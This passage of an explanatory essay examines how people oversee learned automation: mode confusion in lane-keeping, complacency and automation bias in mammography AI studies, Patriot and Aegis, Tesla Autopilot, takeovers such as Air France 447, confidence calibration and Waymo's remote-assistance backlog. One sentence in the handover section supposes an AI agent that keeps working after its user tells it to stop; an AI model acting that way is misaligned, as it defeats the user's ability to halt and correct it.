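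The method doesn't cover a pilot who is too busy to look at the panel or who can't recall the right mental model. Rushby also kept his models small by describing only the changes between modes and omitting how the aircraft behaves within each one. This simplification is sensible for an autopilot but causes problems when a learned component is involved.

### Driver assistance: the network or the icon?

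In a typical lane-keeping system, a neural network finds the lane markings and conventional code decides whether the steering function is on. If the markings fade and the network loses them, the code switches the steering off but leaves the cruise control running, and a green icon on the dashboard turns grey. A driver who misses the change has lost mode awareness in the same way as the pilots who overlooked the green box. This would happen just as easily if the system used hand-written rules to find the markings.

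The network does add a difficulty, which Degani's three sources help to locate. Drivers rely on the icon to identify the current mode, so a better display or a chime should help. To predict the next change, however, they need to know which faded markings the network will still recognise. A pilot can at least look up the rule by which an autopilot abandons a chosen rate of climb, but the lane finder, like the pedestrian detector, has no such rule.

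Drivers' own accounts are weak evidence about either problem, since Endsley found that people judge their own awareness poorly. A useful road study would record the car's mode and compare it with what the driver believed at that moment. It would also have to compare cars with the same dashboard but different lane finders, because counting confused drivers can't separate the network's contribution to the confusion from the icon's.

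Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, compares phantom braking to automation surprise and mode confusion in aviation, though without data from drivers. The comparison with automation surprise is sound, but mode confusion fits less well because the driver may know exactly which functions are on. Wen also distinguishes cases where a person and a machine observe different things from cases where they interpret the same thing differently. Phantom braking is often a difference in interpretation, in which the driver sees a shadow and the car's software classifies it as an obstacle. A mode display can't prevent this, because the mode hasn't changed.

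### Changes that nobody has declared

The harder case for the interaction claim is a component whose behaviour changes in ways that no designer defined as a mode. A pedestrian detector may work well at noon and badly at dusk. It may detect people on foot reliably but not someone pushing a bicycle, or its behaviour may change after a software update. The dashboard shows "active" in all of these cases.

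These count as changes of mode if a mode is defined broadly, as Degani and colleagues do, as a system's "manner of behavior". The Uber car in Tempe is a good example, if its classifier was a learned component. Each time the classifier changed the woman's label between "vehicle" and "other", it in effect switched the car between a mode that could predict movement and one that could not. No operator could have followed those switches, even with a display that showed each one.

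But Degani and colleagues also treat modes as mutually exclusive, so a system is in only one at any moment. That doesn't fit a detector whose miss rate rises gradually from noon to midnight, because there is no natural point at which a "night mode" begins, and so no obvious moment to warn the driver. Conventional automation can also perform less well without changing modes. A cruise control may hold its speed less accurately on a steep hill, but an engineer can usually calculate the difference, and the driver can see the hill.

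People were already losing track of conventional software because of updates. In Sarter and Woods's survey, 54 reports came from pilots whose entries the 737's computer had rejected. The airline was running three slightly different versions of the software, which required different formats for the same instruction. Some of these rejections contributed to aircraft straying from their assigned altitude. The computer did at least display "Invalid Entry", even if that didn't help pilots find the right format, whereas a retrained detector that has become worse at recognising cyclists displays no error message.

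Rushby's method can give false reassurance when changes are undeclared. Suppose the invented cruise control now has its chime and relies on a network to detect stopped cars. The network misses one in a thousand at noon and one in fifty at dusk. At dusk the cruise control is active and the driver believes it is active, so the model checker reports no disagreement. But the driver may be badly wrong about whether the car will brake, because the miss rate changed within a mode, and the model doesn't represent what happens within modes.

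*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) notes that engineers can build models of machines because they design them, but that models of people are considerably harder to build. A learned component makes the machine hard to model too, because no designer wrote down the conditions under which it changes its behaviour.

Model checking can still be applied to the conventional code around the network. The analyst can assume that the network may output anything at any time, including lane markings that vanish and return at random. If the driver's belief about the mode still always matches the true mode, no behaviour of the network can make the two differ. Rushby used similarly loose descriptions for the autopilot, allowing events in physically impossible orders. The drawback is false alarms, since some of the sequences the model checker finds may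 never happen on a real road.

Designers can also turn some undeclared changes into declared ones. A light sensor could switch the car into a "reduced detection" mode at dusk and tell the driver, much as SMIRK's second network rejects images unlike the training data. Rushby's method would then apply to the new mode. But the designer has to choose the light level that triggers the switch, and the detector may get worse before the light falls that far or for reasons the sensor doesn't measure.

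Rushby suggested checking a mental model of one aircraft against the design of another to show where pilots changing aircraft need training. The same check could work when a conventional program is updated. But when a network is updated, engineers can compare the two versions only on their test images, so they cannot rule out other differences.

Even a perfect mode display wouldn't fully help the driver at dusk, who knows which mode the car is in but misjudges how likely it is to miss something. The driver would have to keep checking a car that is still right 98% of the time to notice that its misses have risen from one in a thousand to one in fifty.

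## Do people stop checking a learned system that is usually right?

People often check a system less the longer it stays right. Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues measured how much this hurts performance in 1993, using a simple program in a flight simulator. The closest test with learned systems comes from breast-cancer screening. Radiologists used older computer aids to mark suspicious areas on mammograms, and now use aids built with deep learning (machine learning with large neural networks).

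### Looking less and deferring more

Complacency is about where people put their attention, while automation bias is about what they decide. A plant operator who stops looking at a gauge is complacent, even if the gauge would have shown nothing wrong. A doctor who studies a whole X-ray, notices an odd shadow and still accepts the computer's "normal" result shows bias without complacency. The two often occur together.

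Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction. A radiologist makes an error of omission by missing a tumour that a computer aid left unmarked, and an error of commission by calling a patient back for tests because the aid marked healthy tissue. Designers can often reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Lowering the score at which the aid marks a spot leaves fewer tumours unmarked but marks more healthy tissue.

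### The 1993 experiment

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves. Its reliability stayed either high or low throughout for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

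After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using one whose reliability changed. The average error rate can't easily explain this, because the changing routine's reliability lay between the two constant levels. More likely, people form an opinion of a steady system early and then stop revising it, whereas a changing system gives them reasons to check again.

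The researchers also tested people whose only task was to watch for malfunctions. These people caught the routine's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant. So people could do the monitoring, and in the busier version they were attending to something else. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review that Parasuraman co-wrote, concluded from later studies that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. However, the sessions with only monitoring lasted just half an hour, which is about when attention began to fail in the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited. A person who only watches might do much worse over a whole shift.

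### When does checking pay?

A competing task matters because it increases what people give up by checking. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss it would cause, is greater than the loss from taking time to check. In the simulator, looking at the automatic routine took time from steering and managing fuel. When Parasuraman and his colleagues removed those tasks, people gave up almost nothing by looking.

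The answer also depends on who bears the loss. Suppose a technician at a chemical plant approves settings that a program proposes. A careful check costs the technician effort worth £0.50 and catches 95% of errors. An error that gets through causes a leak, which costs the technician £1,000 in lost bonuses and costs the company and its neighbours £1 million. The expected benefit of one check is the error rate times 0.95 times the loss:

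| Program's error rate | Benefit to the technician | Benefit to everyone | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | £0.95 | about £950 | £0.50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about £0.10 | about £95 | £0.50 |

At the higher error rate, a self-interested technician checks every setting. Out of 100,000 settings, 100 are wrong. The technician catches 95 of them, and the other five cause leaks. The company then buys a program that makes a tenth as many errors. Checking is no longer worth the technician's effort, so the technician stops, and all ten remaining errors cause leaks, twice as many as before.

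Checking stops being worthwhile for the technician once errors are rarer than about 1 in 1,900, but it remains worthwhile for everyone together until they are rarer than about 1 in 1.9 million. Between those rates, the technician's interest conflicts with the public's. A technician who stops checking at such a rate is complacent, judged by the harm a leak would do to the neighbours, but has not reasoned badly. Telling the technician to be more careful would not change these incentives, but the company could make checks quicker, or plant test errors and reward the technician for finding them.

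The calculation also assumes that people know the error rate, but they usually don't when errors are rare. If one setting in 10,000 is wrong, a technician who has carefully checked 2,000 settings has an 82% chance of never having seen an error. Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, calls such failures black swans and gives the example of a 0.1% failure rate across all users, at which the typical individual never experiences a failure. That person may estimate the risk as zero, and then no penalty, however large, will make checking seem worthwhile.

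Wickens therefore recommends letting people experience a failure during training, so that they have already seen one before it happens at work. He also favours transparency, meaning displays and training that show how the automation works, how confident it is, or what data it used. In 12 of the 15 studies he reviewed, transparency reduced the harm done when automation failed, and it did not increase the harm in the other three. But the display has to be simple, because reading it competes with other tasks for attention.

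### Does "complacency" explain anything?

Some researchers doubt that complacency is a scientific concept at all. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) use it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that researchers treat as an explanation. They argue that the word replaces one label with another without breaking the behaviour down into things researchers can measure, that nobody can show it is false, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover.

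The first two criticisms are easiest to see in an accident report. Suppose an investigator writes that a pilot missed a warning because of complacency. If the only evidence of complacency is the missed warning, the explanation is circular and would fit any missed warning. The NTSB's remark about complacency in the Tempe crash is partly open to this objection, though the investigators also measured how long the operator had been looking down. Dekker and Hollnagel suggest that researchers put less weight on inferred states of mind and describe what people do.

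Parasuraman and two colleagues replied to this line of criticism by defending situation awareness, mental workload and trust, which the critics had also dismissed as folk concepts. They argued that researchers can measure these states through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports, that computer models can supplement the measurements, and that the states are distinct from performance. The distinction from performance matters most, because an explanation is circular if the same observation serves as both cause and result.

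The reply works for complacency only when a study measures checking separately from its outcome. An eye tracker can record how often an operator looked at a gauge, and the calculation above shows how often would have been enough. A researcher can then find an operator who looked too rarely but was lucky, or one who looked often enough and still missed the fault. The 1993 experiment mostly measured missed failures, so it left open whether people hadn't looked or had looked without noticing. But it showed that the misses depended on the workload and on how steady the routine's reliability was, so it did more than relabel them. If varying the routine's reliability had made no difference, the researchers' prediction would have failed.

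### Mammograms with older and newer aids

Radiologists who read screening mammograms decide which women to recall for further tests. Their sensitivity is the percentage of women with cancer whom they recall, and their specificity is the percentage of women without cancer whom they don't recall. If the interaction claim is right, radiologists should tend to miss the cancers that their computer aid misses, whether or not the aid uses deep learning.

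The older evidence includes an experiment by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. Twenty readers judged 60 cases using an older detection aid, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers that the aid failed to mark. A separate group of 19 judged the same cases without it. The readers with the aid caught fewer cancers, and the difference was largest for the cancers it left unmarked.

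Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, ran a similar test with a commercial deep-learning product. Ten readers from the UK's national screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without AI, then the same cases with it six weeks later. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

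This looks like the older result, and it fits the interaction claim well. The same study included 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked. Surprisingly, the readers' specificity on these cases rose from 21% to 39% with the AI, although following its marks would have led them to recall more of these women. So the readers made more errors of omission with the AI but fewer errors of commission.

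One explanation is that the AI's low suspicion scores may have persuaded readers to leave doubtful spots alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade report on the study, describes a normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, with scores of 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on that image without AI, but only two did with it.

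A change in the readers' willingness to recall women could also explain these results. All the readers worked without AI first, and they may have become less willing to recall anyone by the second round. That would have lowered sensitivity and raised specificity, as the researchers found. Having half the readers start with AI would have helped to rule this out. The results on the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly would also help, because a general reluctance to recall women should have lowered sensitivity for those cancers too.

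The eye-tracking results help separate complacency from bias. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one place) per second with AI and 0.47 without. The rate fell by about 6%, while sensitivity fell by almost half. If readers had stopped looking, the fixation rate would probably have changed more. It seems more likely that they looked at the images almost as much as before but judged them differently, although the fixation rate alone doesn't show whether anyone looked at the tumour.

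### Wrong advice under controlled conditions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

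No learned component had produced these suggestions, but the radiologists believed an AI had, and that belief and the display were enough to produce the effect. This is good evidence for the second step of Kaliardos's argument, that people respond to what they see and expect of a system, not to how engineers built it. The experiment is weaker evidence of the effect's size because, as Diagnostic Imaging reported, the researchers didn't compare the results with readings done without AI. Some of the images with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read.

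AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study by a team at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, in which six radiologists read 200 examinations. The team used a real AI system but secretly moved 30% of its recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's advice before deciding, they followed the altered advice in 36% of cases. When they made their own assessment first, they changed a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 34% of cases. An unaided first reading, which is often proposed as a way to prevent automation bias, therefore made little difference here.

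When the radiologists saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI, both rates fell to about 17 or 18%. This supports Wickens's case for transparency. But the radiologists always used the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Automation bias also explains only part of the 36%. Working alone, the radiologists were wrong on about 14% of the unaltered cases, so they would probably have chosen some of the wrong categories without any advice.

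All of these experiments used far more AI errors than readers would meet in a clinic. In the study by Taib and colleagues, the AI was wrong on 28 of 60 cases. Detection rates in practice could be lower or higher than in these experiments. Readers who meet so many errors might become suspicious and defer to the AI less than they would at work, where it is nearly always right. But they may also take less care in a test, when no patient depends on the answer.

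### Why screening can improve anyway

Large trials of AI in screening have gone well. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

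The trial also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Cancers that readers missed because the AI had missed them should often be found this way. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so there was no sign that over-reliance had cancelled out the gains. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

These results are compatible with the reader experiments. Suppose an aid marks 90 of every 100 cancers. Working alone, readers find 72 of those 90 and 7 of the 10 that the aid would miss, for a total of 79. With the aid, they find 81 of the marked cancers but only 4 of the unmarked ones, for a total of 85. Screening has improved overall, yet 3 women have a missed cancer that a radiologist working alone would have found. A regulator who looks only at the total won't see that readers now miss more of the cancers that human oversight was supposed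 to catch.

AI can also guide attention well. In an experiment described by the Radiological Society of North America, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI support, they distinguished cancer from normal tissue more accurately, and there was no evidence that their average reading time changed. The experimenters had not deliberately included many AI errors, which probably explains much of the contrast with the studies above.

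The similarity between older and newer aids supports the interaction claim but doesn't rule out that machine learning makes a difference. The newer aids are more accurate, many display a score where older ones only placed a mark, and readers expect more of something called AI. Clinics also use the newer aids differently. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* lists three roles for AI: replacing one of two readers, sorting examinations by risk, and advising a reader directly. MASAI tested a whole way of organising the work, so its results can't isolate how advice affects a radiologist's judgment.

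Many of the older aids were themselves partly learned. They measured features that engineers had chosen, such as the shape and brightness of a spot, and then passed the measurements to a small trained classifier. A cleaner test would show all readers the same wrong marks but tell half of them that the marks came from written rules. Dratsch and colleagues came close to this design, but told everyone that the source was AI.

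### When a person and an AI do worse than one of them alone

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies cast doubt on whether a doctor and an AI together do better than either alone. Hospitals often assume they will, because each can catch the other's mistakes.

The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). People working with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as text, tended to show gains. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the combination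 tended to do worse than the AI alone.

One plausible reason is that working well with the system depends on knowing when to overrule it, and people who are worse at the task are often worse at spotting the system's mistakes. If so, human checking will add less as AI improves, even if people stay as careful as before. The meta-analysis covers many tasks and designs, so its average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

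A later trial described by Sánchez fits the pattern. Doctors worked through written cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4 and some without. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, the others scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the gap could be wider with current models. MASAI can't show whether AI alone would also outperform doctors using it in screening, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone.

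The doctors in the GPT-4 trial would have scored about 92% if they had copied the model's answers, so overreliance does not explain their poor results. They seem to have made too little use of good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. This is the opposite of automation bias, and training against one may make the other worse. Sánchez also reports a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled even doctors who had been trained in how AI works.

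### Two missile systems

An organisation can influence how much its operators rely on automation, and the US military provides an example. Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, two air-defence systems that find incoming aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire at them without a human command. Both identify a target from information such as its speed, position and response to an electronic identity check. The systems have similar automatic and semi-automatic modes, but the Army and Navy used them very differently.

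The Army favoured speed, and its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. Critics said that the training relied on rote drills. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units misidentified two friendly aircraft, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target. These were errors of commission that the requirement for human approval did not prevent.

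The checking calculation makes the Army's policy easier to understand. A ballistic missile leaves its target very little time, so a delay for checking can do more harm than a mistaken shot. An aircraft usually allows more time, and mistakenly firing at a friendly one is much worse. The habit of not checking made sense against missiles but was therefore dangerous when the radar track was an aircraft.

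The Navy preferred human judgment. Several trained sailors take part in identifying each target on an Aegis ship, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the identification equipment might be faulty. But in 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* had shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military aircraft.

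Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation can encourage either kind of error. The cases are too few to show which policy is safer, and we can't infer from the 1991 manual how the *Vincennes* crew had trained three years earlier. But the cases show that two organisations can have opposite problems with very similar automation. How much people check depends on their organisation's rules and training as well as on the technology, and this should also be true of learned systems.

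### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot can steer the car and control its speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. In the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Shortly before the crash, Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, had tried the system and admitted in an email that he missed exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". He knew this was not a recommended use, and said so in the same email.

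The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, examined nearly 1,000 crashes. According to Kahn and colleagues, it found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. It also concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. The regulator was treating inattention as a problem that manufacturers should expect and design for, as Bainbridge recommended, and not just as the driver's fault.

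Unlike the technician in the chemical plant, drivers bear much of the loss themselves, since a driver who misjudges Autopilot may die. So a conflict between private and public interests can't be the main reason drivers stop watching the road. They more likely underestimate the error rate, and Wickens uses a Tesla crash as his example of a failure that the user had never experienced. Product names such as "Full Self-Driving" may also lead drivers to expect a low error rate before they have used the system.

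In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them a software update. The update made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on the steering function, and suspended the function for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers received a written summary, which they could skip, but no training. In April 2024, the regulator opened a new investigation that covered the update.

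The crash figures fit the interaction claim but can't measure it, because they don't show how many kilometres people drove with Autopilot while paying attention or how often drivers caught its mistakes. There is also no similar car with hand-written vision software for comparison. As the calculation makes clear, the risk of having the steering function suspended under the update gives drivers a reason to satisfy the attention monitor but does not correct a belief that the car never makes mistakes. A driver can keep both hands on the wheel without checking what the car is about to do.

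## Can a person take over when a learned system reaches its limits?

A driver who has stopped checking what the car is doing may still have to take over when the car can't cope. The handover has five steps:

1. The system detects that it has reached a limit.
2. It alerts the person.
3. The person works out what is happening.
4. The person decides what to do.
5. The person acts, and the controls respond.

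Each step can fail even if the earlier ones went well. A lane-keeping system may mistake a line of tar for a lane marking and follow it without detecting a problem. The alert may be only an icon that turns grey, which the driver may miss. A driver who looks up from a phone may see the stopped lorry ahead but not the car alongside, and swerve when braking would have been safer. A driver who decides correctly may still turn the wheel too far. An AI agent may keep working after its user tells it to stop.

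### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The final report of the BEA, the French authority that investigates air accidents, describes a handover in which conventional automation detected its limit and the crew could not recover.

Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers detected that the measured speeds disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic throttle. The captain was on his rest break, and the two copilots got a warning that the autopilot was off but no clear message explaining why.

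Eleven seconds after the disconnection, one copilot said that they had lost the speeds. Neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which gives the pitch and thrust to set. The copilot at the controls had already raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and slowed down. In less than a minute it was outside its safe flight range, and it then stalled because its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, although the speed on the left-hand display had been wrong for only 29 seconds.

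A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. It then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the computers rejected angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots. When the copilot later correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

The copilots had never practised manual handling or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. The BEA also found that other crews had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure after losing their airspeed readings, so the problem went beyond these two pilots. It concluded that the industry had assumed in its safety model that a crew would first steady the aircraft and then quickly diagnose the fault. A crew too surprised to do either can't go on to choose a procedure.

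### Does more automation make takeovers worse?

Air France 447 was one of many such accidents. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley cites a count of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding or working with the automation. She proposes an "automation conundrum", in which people overseeing a system become less aware of critical information and less able to take over as the system gains more automation and that automation becomes more reliable. Accident counts can't test this, because they leave out the flights on which pilots took over successfully.

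Experiments can test whether a person can take over by giving people different amounts of automation for the same task and then making the automation fail. The amount, called the degree of automation, rises when the automation does more of a given job, and when it moves from gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call the expected result a "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. A higher degree of automation should improve performance while the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails.

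Their evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, led by Onnasch. It ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by results, and measured how well the two rankings agreed on a scale from -1 to 1. The average was 0.51 for routine performance, so more automation usually helped. Nine of the experiments also made people do the task by hand after the automation broke down, and the average for their performance then was -0.34. More automation worsened performance after the breakdown in five of the nine, improved it in one, and had little or no effect in three.

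The effect looked much stronger when the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. The average for performance after a breakdown was then about -0.9, but it came from only two experiments. If the pattern is real, designers concerned about handover should let the person keep choosing what to do. Wickens recommends this for safety-critical systems but acknowledges that it gives up some of the benefit of automation.

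Most participants in the 18 experiments were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator of their control room. More automation did not harm the crews' performance when something failed, and their situation awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning had argued in an earlier exchange that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks may not carry over.

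Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the effect. The automation, a computerised guide to operating procedures, never failed. The fault was a stuck valve in the plant, which a working guide may well help a crew deal with. In the awareness test, operators had to identify which plant measurements were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Each condition had only eight crews, which may be too few to reveal a difference. The operators also reported more trouble staying involved as the automation increased.

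The objection about the valve is strong if "automation failure" means a breakdown of the automation itself. Skraaning and Jamieson developed their taxonomy, which also counts failures in the equipment that automation depends on, partly in response to this objection. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex workplaces. For cars, the student experiments may be the better guide, since most drivers have far less training than a nuclear crew.

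### Takeover times on the road

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. Take-over time was the time from an alert, or from a visible event such as an obstacle, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies' 520 average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

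A car at 120 km/h covers about 33 metres every second:

| Situation | Time | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Average in highly urgent situations | 2.25 s | 75 m |
| Average over all conditions | 2.72 s | 91 m |
| Average with a device in the hand | 3.61 s | 120 m |
| Average in situations with low urgency | 3.95 s | 132 m |
| Too short for a fully distracted driver, in one earlier review, if the warning is less than | 7 s | 233 m |
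| Adequate warning, in another earlier review | 10 s | 333 m |

These distances include only how far the car travels before the driver first acts. Under hard braking (slowing by 7 metres per second every second), the car would need almost 80 metres more to stop.

SMIRK, the experimental braking system described earlier, brakes by itself, probably because a driver might not react in time. Suppose it instead alerted the driver when it detected a pedestrian 80 metres ahead. At its top speed of 70 km/h, the car would travel 53 metres in 2.72 seconds, leaving 27 metres, which is about what it needs to stop. A driver who took any longer to start braking would hit the pedestrian.

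Drivers who took a long time to take over could sometimes have done so sooner. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which people had no reason to hurry. But some of the differences reflect what the driver was doing. In studies that directly compared holding a device with not holding one, holding it added 1.33 seconds, during which a car at motorway speed travels 44 metres. Drivers took over about 1.4 seconds sooner when alerted by a sound or vibration than by a purely visual alert, though few studies tested this.

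People were also one second faster the second time they took over in an experiment. This supports Wickens's advice to let people experience a failure in training, but it also suggests that averages from experiments with repeated takeovers underestimate how long a driver needs to take over for the first time.

Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that averages hide the slow drivers who are most likely to crash. If 99 drivers take 2.5 seconds and one takes 25, the average is about 2.7 seconds, but the slow driver travels more than 800 metres before taking over. They add that the meta-analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well. The copilot of Air France 447 took over quickly by its definition, but the aircraft crashed.

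### Limits that nobody defined

Takeover time is measured from an alert or an event that the driver can see. Conventional automation usually hands over control when it meets a condition that engineers specified, such as the disagreement between airspeed readings on Air France 447. A learned component may have no such condition. A network that misreads a scene still produces an output, often with high confidence, and if nothing detects the mistake, the system never hands over control.

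Conventional automation can also be wrong without any alert, as Boeing's MCAS flight-control software was, but Boeing was able to make that software compare two sensors. Often no second instrument can measure whether a shape in the road is a person, so engineers try to get a warning from the learned component itself.

One method is uncertainty estimation, in which the component gives a confidence with each output. A network that classifies objects typically scores each type and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Engineers can also train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. This resembles the comparison of airspeeds and has a similar weakness. If ice had made all the probes read the same wrong speed, the computers would have found no disagreement. Networks trained on the same images may likewise all make the same mistake.

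A confidence figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the component is right. When a calibrated component reports 90% confidence, it is right 90% of the time. It still makes mistakes, and someone has to choose how low the confidence must fall before the driver gets an alert.

Consider an invented lane-keeping network that makes one judgment per kilometre. Over 100,000 kilometres, it gives these confidences, all perfectly calibrated:

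- 50% on 60 kilometres, of which it gets 30 wrong.
- 90% on 300 kilometres, of which it gets 30 wrong.
- 99% on 3,000 kilometres, of which it gets 30 wrong.
- 99.99% on the remaining 96,640 kilometres, of which it gets about 10 wrong.

The designer could choose any of three thresholds:

| Alert when confidence is | Errors with an alert | Errors without an alert | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or lower | 30 | 70 | 30 |
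| 90% or lower | 60 | 40 | 300 |
| 99% or lower | 90 | 10 | 3,270 |

With the strictest threshold, the driver would get an alert about every 30 kilometres, or every quarter of an hour on a motorway, and 97% of the alerts would be false. Drivers would soon learn to ignore them or switch them off, which Wickens calls the "cry wolf" effect. With the loosest threshold, half of the alerts would be real, but most errors would occur without an alert. Catching the last ten errors would require alerting the driver on every kilometre. A better network would reduce the trade-off by separating its mistakes more clearly from its correct judgments.

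Poor calibration makes this worse, and the dashboard doesn't show it. Suppose that at dusk the network gives 99.99% confidence on the 3,000 kilometres where 99% would have been accurate. The strictest threshold now catches 60 errors instead of 90. The driver sees fewer alerts and may conclude that the car is doing better.

Good calibration on test data is also weak evidence that a network will be well calibrated on kinds of input the test data did not include. If a network's only labels are "pedestrian", "vehicle" and "bicycle", the probabilities it assigns to them must add up to 100% even when the camera shows a horse. Engineers therefore add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, as in SMIRK's second network. The National Academies call this competence modelling, and give the example of a diagnostic system that should detect when an X-ray shows a disease absent from its training data.

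The check for unfamiliar inputs is usually also learned from examples. According to the National Academies, it works only if the training data vary in all the important ways that new situations will differ, and nobody can confirm this before the system is used. A detector trained on images with different weather may be good at noticing unusual weather but poor at noticing an unusual vehicle. Their report, which covers research up to the end of 2024, lists the lack of general methods for representing and calibrating uncertainty among the remaining research gaps.

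Learned and conventional components differ here mostly in the first step of the handover. If an alert comes, the driver's problem is much the same whether a network or a hand-written rule triggered it.

### When the person is somewhere else

Driverless taxis have nobody at the wheel, so companies use remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere respond to the cars' requests for help. According to Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, said that such cars generally stop and request help when they are uncertain how to proceed. A remote worker therefore does not have to take the wheel within three seconds. But each worker serves many cars, and a citywide event can make all of those cars request help at once.

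This happened to Waymo on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. The power cut affected 130,000 customers at one point. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

The cars' rule was to treat dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But they sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The power cut caused a sudden peak in these requests, and the backlog delayed the answers, which added to the congestion.

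A backlog can grow quickly even if remote workers answer every request correctly and at their usual speed. Suppose 20 workers take 30 seconds over each request, so they can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary day the cars send 10 a minute. During a power cut they send 60, so the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that asks for help then will wait 15 minutes.

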